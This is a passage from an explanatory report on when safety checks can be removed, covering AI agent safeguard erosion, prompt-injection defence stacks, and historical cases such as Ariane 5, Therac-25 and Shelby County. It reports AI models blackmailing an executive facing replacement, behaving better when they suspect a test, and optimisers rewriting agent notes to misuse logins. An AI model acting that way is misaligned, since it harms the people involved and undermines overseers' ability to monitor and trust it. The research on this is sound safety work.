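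### What the harm audits missed

Several rules also checked for harm. The table gives the AppWorld results for six loops under each rule. The last column shows how often the final versions misused another user's login when the team replaced the main model with the weaker Qwen3-30B.

| Acceptance rule | Loops that ended unprotected | Average final margin | Harm under the weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
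| Any improvement | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| Improvement, and no new harm in the batch | 1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| Improvement, and an audit of 120 harmful-case runs | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| Improvement, and an audit with each safeguard removed in turn | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
| Significant improvement | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The 120-run audit kept every harness safe under the main model. But five of the six final versions had a margin of 1, so losing one more safeguard could expose them. Like measuring again after removing X, the audit prevents removal of the last necessary safeguard but allows the removals before it.

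The audit failed to preserve safeguards only where they overlapped. In a version of OpsSim where exactly one safeguard blocked each danger, it rejected all 23 harmful deletions that the any-improvement rule had accepted, and every loop kept all four safeguards.

One AppWorld loop rejected any edit that caused new harm in the batch. Over three rounds, it accepted the deletion of the account check, the owner label and the general instruction, leaving only the matching rule. No new harm appeared in any round. The final version did harm in 2.5% of runs under the main model, but in 57.5% under Qwen3-30B.

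So and colleagues compared only the final versions that were still safe under the main model, to separate lost redundancy from cases that were already unsafe. With Qwen3-30B, versions produced by rules without a significance test misused logins in 30% of runs, compared with 0.4% for versions produced by the significance rule.

This happened because the main model could rely on either the owner label or the matching rule, while the weaker model relied mainly on the label. Final versions led to harm in 2 of 200 runs with the label and at least one other safeguard, 9 of 40 with the label alone, and 89 of 200 without the label. The change of model was thus a common cause that weakened several safeguards at once.

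The margin was only a rough guide to harm under the new model because it counts safeguards as equal if the old model could use any of them. The average harm after removing one safeguard at random gave a better ranking, but it takes many more runs to measure.

Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few operators would choose it for this work. With two stronger models that could do the tasks, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, the difference was only 2.5 percentage points. The experiment shows what can happen if an operator changes models without repeating the safety tests, but not how often it happens or how large the effect usually is.

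### Two remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to freeze the safety text so the improvement loop cannot change it. In four AppWorld loops with free rewriting, this preserved every safeguard, and the agents solved more tasks than those from any other free-rewriting arrangement. In three-step OpsSim, freezing only the instruction to ask the owner kept all six loops protected but reduced task success by about 5 percentage points compared with the any-improvement rule.

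However, someone must know which text matters for safety. One loop left the frozen text alone but added advice elsewhere against "extra profile/account checks". GEPA, a publicly available optimiser, did something similar in two of three runs: it kept the login rules word for word but rewrote the notes to tell the agent to use the stored login details. Under the weaker model, those two versions misused logins in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original. These numbers are too small to estimate how common the problem is, but reading the safety rules alone would not have revealed it.

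The other remedy is to audit every one-layer ablation. Before accepting an edit to the safety text, the rule removes each remaining safeguard in turn and checks that harm stays within the limit. This use of leave-one-out tests whether the system still has a backup, rather than how much each safeguard is worth. In AppWorld, the rule kept all six loops protected with no loss of task success. It used 1,228 audit runs across the six loops, roughly as many as the 120-run harm audit.

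This protection reduced task completion much more where the safeguards interfered with the work. In three-step OpsSim, the rule kept three safeguards and every loop stayed protected, but the agents solved 65% of ordinary tasks instead of all of them. The audit also used only 30 runs for each ablation. A version with a true harm rate of 10%, twice the limit, would pass this test 18% of the time. In AppWorld, 4 of the rule's 22 decisions were wrong acceptances for this reason.

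It also tests whole safeguards and can miss weaker wording. In all three loops with free rewriting, it allowed edits that weakened the matching rule. Such edits are probably more common in practice than deletions, since the models in these loops rarely deleted a safeguard and mostly rewrote the checks inside it. One proposal changed the account check so that it applied only when the agent was already unsure who owned the login. Used alone, the new wording allowed harm in 63% of runs, compared with 38% for the original.

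An operator can apply the ablation audit by hand to a proposed removal by taking the check out, switching off each remaining check in turn, and running seeded demands each time. By the rule of three, about 60 demands without harm would support an upper limit of 5% on the rate of harm for each check switched off, so a system with four remaining checks would need about 240 demands in total. The audit does not cover the loss of two further checks at once.

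### How far the findings extend

So and colleagues studied two environments, each with one kind of harm and four written safeguards. Most loops proposed a deletion every round, whether or not a real optimiser would have. The results therefore show how acceptance rules respond to such proposals, not how quickly deployed agents lose safeguards.

The team recorded 177 predictions before the relevant tests. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Among the 14 tests behind the main claims, only 7 held. In three of the others, the effect was in the expected direction but fell short of the threshold. Two effects were stronger than predicted, and two rules that checked for harm did worse than predicted. The failures did not reverse any main claim, but they make the exact numbers less reliable than the general pattern. The team also came to distinguish drift from selection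 partly because it had first predicted selection in AppWorld and could not reproduce it.

Capable models may also avoid some harms without a written safeguard. In a simulated shop, the team deleted the instruction to ask for confirmation before changing a customer's records, and the main model still asked before all 136 changes. The instruction was redundant because the model already asked by default, so trials with that model could not show whether a replacement model would need it.

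## What happens when conditions change or the check is no longer there to deter

An ablation tests a check on the cases that arrived during the trial, alongside the other parts the system had then. If people did not know the check was off, the results also reflect how they behave when they believe it is on. The cases, the other parts and people's behaviour can all change after the operator removes the check.

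Suppose there are several kinds of demand, such as data leaks and deletions. For each kind k, let nₖ be the number of demands a month while check Y is in place, and nₖ′ the number once it is gone. Let mₖ be the share that the rest of the system misses, and cₖ the share of those misses that Y stops. Then

harm added by removing Y = Σ nₖmₖcₖ + Σ (nₖ′ − nₖ)mₖ

The first sum covers Y's unique catches. The second is the harm from actions that people attempt only because Y is gone, so it measures deterrence. A trial that nobody knows about measures only the first sum, and only for the current values of n, m and c.

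Suppose that of 100 demands each month, 99 are leaks and one is a deletion. Check X misses 1% of leaks and 50% of deletions, and check Y stops 90% of what X misses.

| What changes after the trial | Harm added by removing Y, per month |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3 |
| Half of the 100 demands are now deletions | 23 |
| An update makes X miss 20% of leaks | 18 |
| People attempt 40 more deletions because Y is gone | 21 |

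The trial result is 1.3 in every row. A longer trial would make that figure more precise but would not show which row will apply next.

### Ariane 5: a flight outside the old range

When the mix of cases changes, known as a distribution shift, a protection that was useless before can become necessary. The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. In *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), Jacques-Louis Lions and his inquiry board traced the loss to a few lines of software that had worked on Ariane 4.

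Two identical units measured the rocket's position and movement, one in control and the other on standby. Their software included a function that aligned the sensors before launch. The function had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because, on earlier Ariane rockets, this let the countdown restart quickly after a late hold. Launch teams had used that feature once, in 1989.

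The function converted some large-format numbers into 16-bit integers, which cannot exceed 32,767. A larger number would cause an error, and the specification required a unit to shut down after any error. The engineers found seven variables that could cause this error. They protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that the other three either were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

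One of the three unprotected values depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The reasoning held on Ariane 4 because the rocket could not gain enough horizontal velocity in the first 40 seconds to reach the limit. Ariane 5 gained it five times as fast. At 36.7 seconds the value exceeded the limit and the standby unit shut down. The active unit failed the same way about a twentieth of a second later and sent diagnostic data to the main computer. The computer treated this as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

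The backup failed because it ran the same software on the same flight. The Ariane programme had planned mainly for random hardware faults. An identical spare is a good defence against those but none against a design error, which is a common-cause failure.

An ablation on Ariane 4 would have correctly shown that protecting this variable changed nothing, and a thousand more Ariane 4 flights would have given the same result. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk only for flights like those already made, so it would not have applied to Ariane 5, which was a different rocket.

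The engineers had the information they needed, but Lions and his colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification. The source code did not explain why these three variables were unprotected, and the volume of other documents hid the reason from outside reviewers. The original test plan included the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 the project team replaced them with software models, partly because they considered the units already qualified. A ground test with simulated acceleration signals would have exposed the fault.

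The board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption about the values the equipment provides and check it against the limits on the equipment's use. An operator who removes a check can do the same by writing down the range of cases in which the check was redundant. This is harder for an AI system, where the range may be a list of tools, tasks and types of user rather than a range of velocities. But the need is similar, as the poor results of Yang's rule layer on a separate set of cases showed.

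The accident is a poor argument for keeping every inherited feature, because Ariane 5 needed the alignment function only before lift-off. The project kept it running after lift-off so that the two rockets would have common software. The board's first recommendation was to switch the function off after lift-off and to run no software in flight unless the flight needs it. The project had carried over both the unnecessary running time and the decision to leave the function partly unprotected, without checking whether either suited the new rocket.

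### Therac-25: interlocks that hid a software fault

A check can also become necessary because another part of the system changes. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, killing some and seriously injuring others (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

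The earlier Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the machine was set up unsafely. The manufacturer did not duplicate all of them in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The new machine still had interlocks that cut the power after a hardware malfunction, but the computer monitored them, according to *Therac-25 software development and design*. These interlocks were little help when the computer set up the machine wrongly.

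This happened twice in 1986 at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, and both patients died. Each time, an operator selected X-ray treatment by mistake and quickly changed it to electron treatment. If the operator finished the correction within about eight seconds, the software missed part of the change. The machine could then fire a very strong beam without the parts that should have weakened and spread it.

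*The Therac-25 Incidents* explains that the Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. Its good safety record therefore reflected the combination of software and interlocks, and was weak evidence about the software alone.

Signs of the fault had appeared earlier on a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago, where fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine. The students made more mistakes at the keyboard and corrected them in unusual ways. After the Tyler accidents, a physicist there found that certain sequences of corrections blew the fuses, and traced this to the same fault. The hardware protection had been responding to a real problem, but the staff had thought the fuses were unreliable.

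An operator of the Therac-20 could have distinguished careful software from faulty software by counting interlock activations and explaining each one, but not by counting injuries. Operators need the same information before removing any check that sits behind another, because an unexplained activation may mark a fault that no other check would have caught.

The last of the six accidents, in January 1987, involved a different software error, so correcting the first one would not have made the interlocks unnecessary. Much of their value lay in stopping the beam whatever caused the unsafe arrangement, including causes nobody had thought of.

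The other parts of a software system change often. An operator may remove Y because X covers it, and a year later another team may replace X without knowing that anyone depended on it. The switch to a weaker model in *Masked Erosion* was such a change. Keeping a second check does not fully solve the problem if it shares a dependency with the first. In *The Therac-25*, her 30-year retrospective, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

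### Shelby County and the deterrence argument

The remaining possibility is that people attempt more harm once the check is gone. The best-documented dispute about this concerns preclearance, the federal approval that some American states and localities needed before changing their voting rules. Under Section 5 of the 1965 Voting Rights Act, they had to show that a change had no discriminatory purpose or effect. Section 4 selected these places with a formula based on their use of voting tests and their low registration or turnout in the 1960s and early 1970s.

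In *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Supreme Court (2013) struck down the formula by five votes to four, which left Section 5 with almost nowhere to apply. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, noted that the US Attorney General had objected to 14.2% of proposed changes in the first decade, but to 0.16% in the last decade before Congress renewed the law in 2006. He also pointed out that Black and white turnout had become nearly equal in the covered states, and he gave the Act much of the credit. But he held that the Act's "current burdens" must be justified by "current needs".

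The low objection rate contributed to the decision, but the main legal ground was that Congress had kept a formula based on decades-old data, and so treated some states differently from others without a current reason.

Roberts also rejected the reply that the covered places behaved well because Section 5 deterred them. He wrote that on this theory the law would be "effectively immune from scrutiny", since its defenders could attribute any clean record to deterrence. This is a serious objection to keeping any dormant check, because if defenders can cite both a record of catching problems and a record of catching none, no record could count against the check.

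Ginsburg (2013), in *Shelby County v. Holder*, replied with the umbrella comparison and a problem she called a catch-22. If the law was working, there would be less evidence of discrimination, and opponents would say it was no longer needed. If it was not working, there would be plenty of evidence but little reason to renew it.

She also had evidence that the objection rate understated what preclearance did:

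- **Objections as a count.** Federal officials made 490 objections between 1965 and 1982, and 626 between 1982 and 2004. That is about 29 and 28 a year. The rate fell partly because places submitted far more changes.
- **Proposals that never reached an objection.** Between 1982 and 2006, objections blocked more than 700 changes. Over roughly the same period, places altered or withdrew more than 800 others after federal officials asked for more information.
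- **Informal consultation.** Many places discussed their plans with the Department of Justice before submitting anything, so some changes never entered the statistics.

Counting only formal objections therefore probably misses about half of the proposals that preclearance stopped or altered. The share is uncertain, because a jurisdiction might withdraw a harmless proposal to save trouble. A safety team makes the same mistake if it counts only blocked actions and leaves out those that a user or agent changed in response to a question from the check.

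The majority's claim of a decline also has support. *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Komisarchik and White, 2025) reports only 76 objections between 2000 and 2012, or about six a year, so objections had become less frequent even in absolute number. Neither figure can show whether officials had stopped wanting to discriminate or had learned which changes would draw an objection.

### What happened after preclearance ended

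Less than 24 hours after the decision, the attorney general of Texas announced that a voter identification law that federal review had suspended would take effect. Komisarchik and White found that the share of formerly covered states with a photo identification law rose about 44 percentage points more than the share in other states. This is good evidence that preclearance had been holding such laws back.

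Studies disagree about whether the changes reduced voting. Komisarchik and White found that the gaps in registration and turnout between white voters and Black or Hispanic voters did not widen significantly. Raze (2022), in *Voting rights and the resilience of Black turnout*, also found that the Black-white turnout gap did not widen. One likely reason is that the laws states can now pass are much weaker than literacy tests, which remain illegal. In one study that Komisarchik and White cite, at most 0.31% of voters in Michigan and Florida had voted without identification.

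Morris and Miller (2025), in *How the Supreme Court Exploded the Racial Turnout Gap*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used nearly a billion voter records from 2008 to 2022 to compare formerly covered counties with similar counties that had never been covered. The gap between white and nonwhite turnout grew everywhere after 2012, but on average it grew twice as fast in the formerly covered counties. Billings, Braun and colleagues (2022), who combined individual voting records with data on small neighbourhoods, also found that Black turnout fell relative to white turnout. The effect was concentrated in counties with larger Black and Hispanic populations.

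The effect probably varies a lot from place to place, so an average over all of them can hide it, and a few elections may be too few to reveal it. The finer data and the longer series both suggest some harm. But researchers chose different comparison groups, and the evidence on turnout is much less settled than the evidence on laws.

Preclearance also protected outcomes other than turnout. Most of the proposals officials reviewed could weaken minority votes without preventing anyone from voting, for example by redrawing districts. Komisarchik and White cite work finding that district maps in formerly covered areas did not reduce minority representation after the decision.

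All of these studies cover a period when another safeguard, Section 2 of the Act, was still in place. Section 2 bans discriminatory voting rules nationwide and lets people challenge them in court. In 2013 the majority described it as permanent and not at issue. In spring 2026 the Court struck down Louisiana's congressional map in a case that concerned Section 2. PBS News's *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026) describes the ruling as weakening the Act and reports that the state approved a new map a month later. Evidence that ending preclearance did little harm between 2013 and 2022 may therefore not apply to the years after 2026.

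### AI models that behave differently in tests

Something like deterrence can occur in AI systems if a model acts differently when it appears to believe someone is watching. Three studies from 2025 measured how models respond to signs that they are in a test, a closely related effect.

Models can often recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92.

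Models have behaved better when they concluded that they were being tested. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* placed models in a simulated company, where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it concluded that the situation was a test. The researchers did not assign these conclusions at random, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

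*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides better causal evidence. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it, so some of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

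The results come from models that are now old, and they concern tests rather than monitors. They suggest that a monitor could deter a model, but they do not measure how much any particular monitor does.

When a monitor rarely flags anything, the reason can be hard to determine. The model may never attempt harm, it may hold back because of the monitor, or it may do harm that the monitor cannot detect. An ablation in a test environment may not distinguish these cases. If the model recognises the test, it may behave well with or without the monitor, which will make the monitor look useless.

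A better experiment separately varies whether the monitor is running and what the model is told about monitoring, using a copy of the system where no real harm can follow. If harmful attempts increase when the model is told that nothing is monitoring it, whether or not the monitor is on, this is evidence of deterrence. If attempts stay the same but more of them succeed with the monitor off, the monitor works by blocking them. If neither happens, the monitor may be unnecessary for these cases. The results can still mislead if the model does not believe what it is told, so the researchers should also check its reasoning for signs that it suspects a test.

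### Signs that a dormant check is needed again

An operator who removes or disables a check can record what the decision assumed, and watch for evidence against it.

| The decision assumed that | Signs that this has changed |
|---|---|
| Future cases would resemble past ones | New tools, users or tasks; measured values near the edge of the recorded range |
| The other checks would keep working | A new model or software version; changed release rules; fewer reviewers; unexplained blocks or faults |
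| People and models would behave the same | More attempts that other checks stop; the return of proposals that the check once blocked |

Most of these signs appear before any harm does. The operator knows in advance when a new model or rocket will be introduced, and can require a fresh test first. A gradual shift in traffic is easier to miss, so the operator needs to measure traffic regularly.

An operator can notice lost deterrence by tracking how many actions the remaining checks block. Suppose X stops 90% of harmful actions and blocked 90 a month while Y was in place. If X blocks 270 a month after Y is removed, people are probably attempting 300 harmful actions a month instead of 100, and 30 are getting through. This method works only if X can detect the new attempts. If only Y can detect them, the operator needs to keep Y running in shadow mode.

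### How to tell deterrence from uselessness

Roberts's objection has force only if no evidence could disprove a claim of deterrence. Ginsburg accepted that an unsupported claim of deterrence would not justify keeping a remedy forever, so she and Roberts disagreed mainly about whether Congress had enough evidence.

If a check deters people, behaviour should differ between places with the check and similar places without it, even in matters that the check does not review. Komisarchik and White describe two experiments that tested this. In 2012, researchers sent questions about voting to local election officials and compared how they replied to people of different ethnic groups. Officials discriminated in the country as a whole, but not in places subject to preclearance, even though nobody reviewed such replies. A similar study after the *Shelby County* decision found largely the same national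 result, but the formerly covered places no longer differed from the rest. A useless check would not produce this pattern, but other things also changed between the two studies, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Removing a check should also have the greatest effect where people had tried to do harm before. Morris and Miller found this pattern in turnout, with especially large effects in counties where the Department of Justice had previously blocked a policy.

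Comparing how often harm occurs with and without the check is harder. Ginsburg cited a study of successful lawsuits under Section 2, which applied nationwide. The covered places had less than a quarter of the population but 56% of the successful suits, even with preclearance in force. This was good evidence that they still posed a greater risk on average, but not that every covered place did. When a lower-court judge broke the figures down by state, the five worst uncovered states had worse records than eight of the covered ones, and two covered states had no successful suits.

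A supervised place may have a clean record because it is supervised. A live trial can help if the operator announces it, because people who don't know the check is gone will behave as if it were still there. The operator can remove the check for some randomly chosen teams, keep it for the others, and compare the number of harmful attempts in each group. The trial has to run long enough for people to notice the change and adapt to it, which may take much longer than counting ordinary catches.

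The Voting Rights Act let jurisdictions leave preclearance individually after complying with the law for ten years, and nearly 200 did. A court could also place a new jurisdiction under preclearance if it found constitutional violations there. An operator can similarly release the lowest-risk users from a check first and keep the check working so that it can be restored.

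## When keeping a check does more harm than good

Keeping a safety check can cause harm, just as removing one can. A check may block safe actions, delay urgent ones, break another check, or make people less careful. If these effects cause more harm than the check prevents, removing it makes the system safer as well as cheaper, and an operator who keeps it out of caution is making a mistake.

### False alarms and delay

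Harmless actions usually far outnumber harmful ones, so false alarms can easily become the greatest harm a check does. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which general-purpose monitors flagged about 70% of successful attacks on AI agents and 29.3% of harmless runs. If one run in 10,000 were a successful attack, the monitors would raise more than 4,000 false alarms for every attack they flagged.

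Some checks do only harm. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each of their safeguards separately on 100 harmless prompts. The model refused 39 of them under an instruction that primed it to refuse, compared with 8 when it had no protection. The instruction blocked nothing itself, so its only effect on these prompts was to make the model refuse requests it would otherwise have answered.

The harm a check does also depends on where it runs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested guards for AI agents that act in a physical setting. One guard model raised false alarms on 2.7% of harmless tasks at the perception stage but on 18.4% at the planning stage, probably because a detailed plan contains verbs that look dangerous out of context.

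One false alarm can also stop an entire task. If an agent refuses a harmless step, the software around it retries, and the same text triggers the same refusal until the task times out. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) cites measurements in which defences raised the share of tasks that timed out from 13% to as much as 99%.

Checks vary widely in how much computation they add. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026), simple rules used little extra energy, while defences that made language models write more text added the most delay. With the defence described in *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026), agents used 1.45 times as many tokens as they did without it.

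People ignore or bypass a troublesome check. *Parallax* (2026) warns that users whose legitimate work is blocked will want to switch the safety layer off, as they did with overzealous antivirus software. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, writes that the most dedicated workers are often the ones who defeat a check, for instance by propping open a locked door, because they want to get the job done. In the Kegworth air crash of 1989, the pilot shut down the wrong engine. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, writes that the pilot disregarded vibration gauges that indicated the mistake, because such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable.

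### Four defences that stopped an agent from working

Checks that work well alone can fail together. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, tested 13 defences against prompt injection, alone and in combinations of up to four. These are some of the results:

| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Average time per harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13.3% | 15 seconds |
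| Boundary markers and a restricted set of tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 23 seconds |
| An action checker and a text cleaner | 50% | 0% | 935 seconds |
| Four defences, including that checker and cleaner | 5% | 0% | 11 seconds |

The stack of four had a perfect security score, but it completed only 2 of 40 harmless tasks. It was also quick, probably because it tended to fail early.

Three of the researchers compared the 38 failures with runs of the same tasks under each defence alone and under smaller combinations. They attributed 30 of the failures (79%) to the defences' combined effects. In 18 of these, no defence produced the failure on its own. In the other 12, one defence had changed or deleted information that a later one needed. The researchers attributed 6 of the remaining failures to a single defence, and the cause of the other 2 was unclear.

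A related test with two of the four defences shows how this happens. The agent had to copy the title "Help me" into a file. The first defence marked the words as untrusted by adding a string of symbols to each word. The second defence normally skips very short text, but the symbols had made the title long enough to inspect. It deleted "Help" as a suspicious command, so the agent wrote only "me". When the researchers reversed the order of the defences, the agent copied the title correctly.

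The perfect security score was also misleading, because an agent that does almost nothing is hard to misuse. Attacks designed for each complete stack succeeded 8 times out of 100 against the four defences, and just as often against the two light ones. The larger stack removed most of the agent's usefulness with no visible gain in security.

The 79% may not be typical, because Chen and colleagues chose to audit this stack for its very lopsided result. But the gap between the two stacks persisted when the researchers doubled the number of harmless runs. The larger stack completed 6.3% of them and the lighter one 70%.

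Stacking does not always have this effect. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) ran four defences for an agent's long-term memory on harmless conversations. Together they increased token use by 4.5%, about the sum of their separate increases, and did not detectably reduce accuracy. However, the defences rarely fired, so they had few chances to interfere with one another. The accuracy measure also missed unnecessary removals by one defence, a filter that judged each retrieved memory. When run alone, this filter withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit found good grounds for only 2 of 50 sampled removals.

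Bhowmik's first estimate of how much that filter reduced accuracy was too high. An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points, but the runs with the filter had also used a different model, which accounted for 2.9 of those points. An operator needs to hold everything else fixed when measuring a check's harm, just as when measuring its benefit.

### Sagan's argument that redundancy can backfire

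After the 11 September 2001 attacks, many American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure (*The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, 2004). He gave three reasons, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes.

An extra part can make a system less safe if its failure destroys the other parts. In Sagan's example, 40% of jet engine failures are violent enough to disable every other engine on the aircraft. Suppose each engine has a small chance p of failing on a flight, and the aircraft can fly on any one engine. The chance of losing all power is then p with one engine, about 0.8p with two and about 1.2p with three. Two engines are safest, because a third adds more risk of a violent failure than it removes by serving as a spare. An extra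 guard poses a similar risk, because the guard may be working for the attackers.

Redundancy also adds complexity. Downer points out that a backup needs another system to detect failures and switch over to it, and that engineers cannot back up every such system because each new backup needs another system to manage it.

Sagan's second reason is social shirking, which means people take less care when they believe someone else will catch the problem. Norman suspects this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. It crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down.

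The third is overcompensation, in which people use up the added safety by taking more risk. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers worried that cold would stiffen a rubber seal in the booster. Managers at the booster's manufacturer first supported a delay, then changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup seal. The cold disabled both seals. Other scholars put more weight on pressure to launch or on NASA's gradual acceptance of known problems.

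Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends on how quickly people slacken as guards are added. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with models in which each extra guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. Together, n guards who each have effectiveness e have an effectiveness of 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

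| Guards | Each extra guard takes off 15 points | Each keeps 85% | Each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Nobody had data to show which column was right. Bunn also described ways a larger force could improve security. Guards who expect to be outnumbered may run away, while a larger force may stand and fight. A larger force can also assign two people to tasks that one traitor could sabotage. Bunn recommended measuring performance in mock attacks with forces of different sizes.

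Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought Sagan had overemphasised the pitfalls, and Bunn notes that Sagan never recommended against hiring more guards. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a guard force and found support for part of Sagan's argument. Infiltration by insiders could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking wasted effort and made infiltration worse, but overcompensation did not backfire by itself. The simulation depends on its assumptions as much as Sagan's model does. These papers show that redundancy can reduce safety, but not how often it does. An operator with a second reviewer can test whether the second review makes the first reviewer less careful by planting errors and comparing how many the first reviewer catches with and without a colleague checking afterwards.

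### The second nurse

Children's hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. In 2016, observers at a hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' records.

For 3,563 of the doses, hospital policy required a double check by two nurses working independently. The nurses worked independently for only 36 of them. For another 3,296, one nurse told the other what to expect, such as the name of the drug. Researchers call this a primed check. The remaining 231 had an incomplete check or none.

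The error rate was 72 per 100 doses with a check and 71 without. These high figures include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment for differences between the nurses, patients and conditions, the odds ratio was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.21. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, and the checks cost the hospital an estimated A$2.7 million a year.

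This is good evidence that the check, as nurses performed it, had little benefit for the effort it took. But the interval is still consistent with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error, and the study did not randomize which doses were checked, so the unchecked ones may have differed in other ways. It also included only 36 independent checks, too few to test the procedure the policy described. The second check was clearly broken, but it may still have been necessary. In a small simulation with planted errors, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses noticed the errors when double-checking, compared with 2 of 22 when single-checking.

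The Sydney nurses also double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy made double-checking optional. These checks were associated with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71, interval 0.54 to 0.95). A colleague's check may be more useful when a nurse is unsure and asks for help than when the nurse needs a signature, but the nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general.

Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that double-checking reduces medication administration errors (*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, 2019). The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American safety organisation, responded that hospitals should still use independent checks, but judiciously (*Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*).

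Evidence of this kind does not always lead to a check's removal. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, which drew on observation of children's wards, describes the primed checks there as "performative at best". A nurse told the researchers that the children's service had refused outright to drop the second signature for oral medicines.

### A rule for the decision

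An operator can compare the two sides with a simple rule. Remove check Y if

C > D × u × L

where C is Y's monthly cost, D is the number of demands a month, u is the share of demands that only Y catches, and L is the average loss from a harm that gets through. Microsoft has used a similar cost model to decide which software tests to skip.

In the earlier example, Y costs $10,000 a month to run on a million actions and makes 9 unique catches in 100 demands. Suppose it also wrongly blocks 4,000 harmless actions, each of which wastes $20 of someone's time. That raises C to $90,000, so Y breaks even if the average harm costs $10,000. If the average harm costs $5,000, Y costs $90,000 and prevents only $45,000 of damage, and the operator should remove it or find a cheaper way to run it.

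C should include any harm Y causes, such as blocking an urgent repair. If Y also deters people from attempting harm, the other side of the rule should include that deterred harm.

**Uncertain catch rates.** The operator rarely knows u exactly, so it helps to repeat the calculation with the upper confidence limit.

| Unique catches | Estimate of u | Upper 95% limit | Break-even loss at the estimate | Break-even loss at the limit |
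|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 100 demands | 9% | 16% | $10,000 | $5,500 |
| 0 in 100 demands | 0% | 3% | None | $30,000 |
| 0 in 1,000 demands | 0% | 0.3% | None | $300,000 |

With no catches, an operator who relied on the estimate would remove the check however bad the harm would be, which is too strong a conclusion from 100 demands. Relying on the limit in every case would keep too many checks, but comparing it with the estimate is a useful test. If both lead to the same decision, the operator probably has enough data about u. Otherwise, more seeded cases may be worth running.

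Rare, very large losses can make a check worth keeping even when most of the harms it prevents are small. Suppose Y catches 9 harms a month, and 999 in 1,000 of them would cost $5,000 but one would cost $20 million. The average is about $25,000, so Y prevents about $225,000 of damage a month and is well worth keeping. But the $20 million case comes up only about once in nine years, so an operator who estimates L from a year of incidents will probably miss it and remove the check. The average is also a poor guide if one loss could bankrupt the company or kill people. The operator then needs a separate limit on how likely that loss may be.

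**Removal that is hard to reverse.** Suppose Y costs $90,000 a month and is equally likely to prevent $20,000 or $140,000 of damage. The average is $80,000, so the rule favours removal. But suppose the operator could learn the true figure within six months. Over five years, the expected gains compared with keeping Y throughout are:

- $600,000 from removing Y permanently now
- $1.89 million from keeping Y for six months, then removing it only if its value is low
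- $1.95 million from removing Y now and restoring it after six months if its value is high

Permanent removal is by far the worst of these options, because the operator cannot act on what it learns during the six months. Removing Y at once is slightly better than waiting if restoring it costs nothing, but waiting is better if restoring it costs more than $120,000. Restoration may take minutes for a software filter but can take years for a team of trained reviewers.

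### Cheaper options than removal

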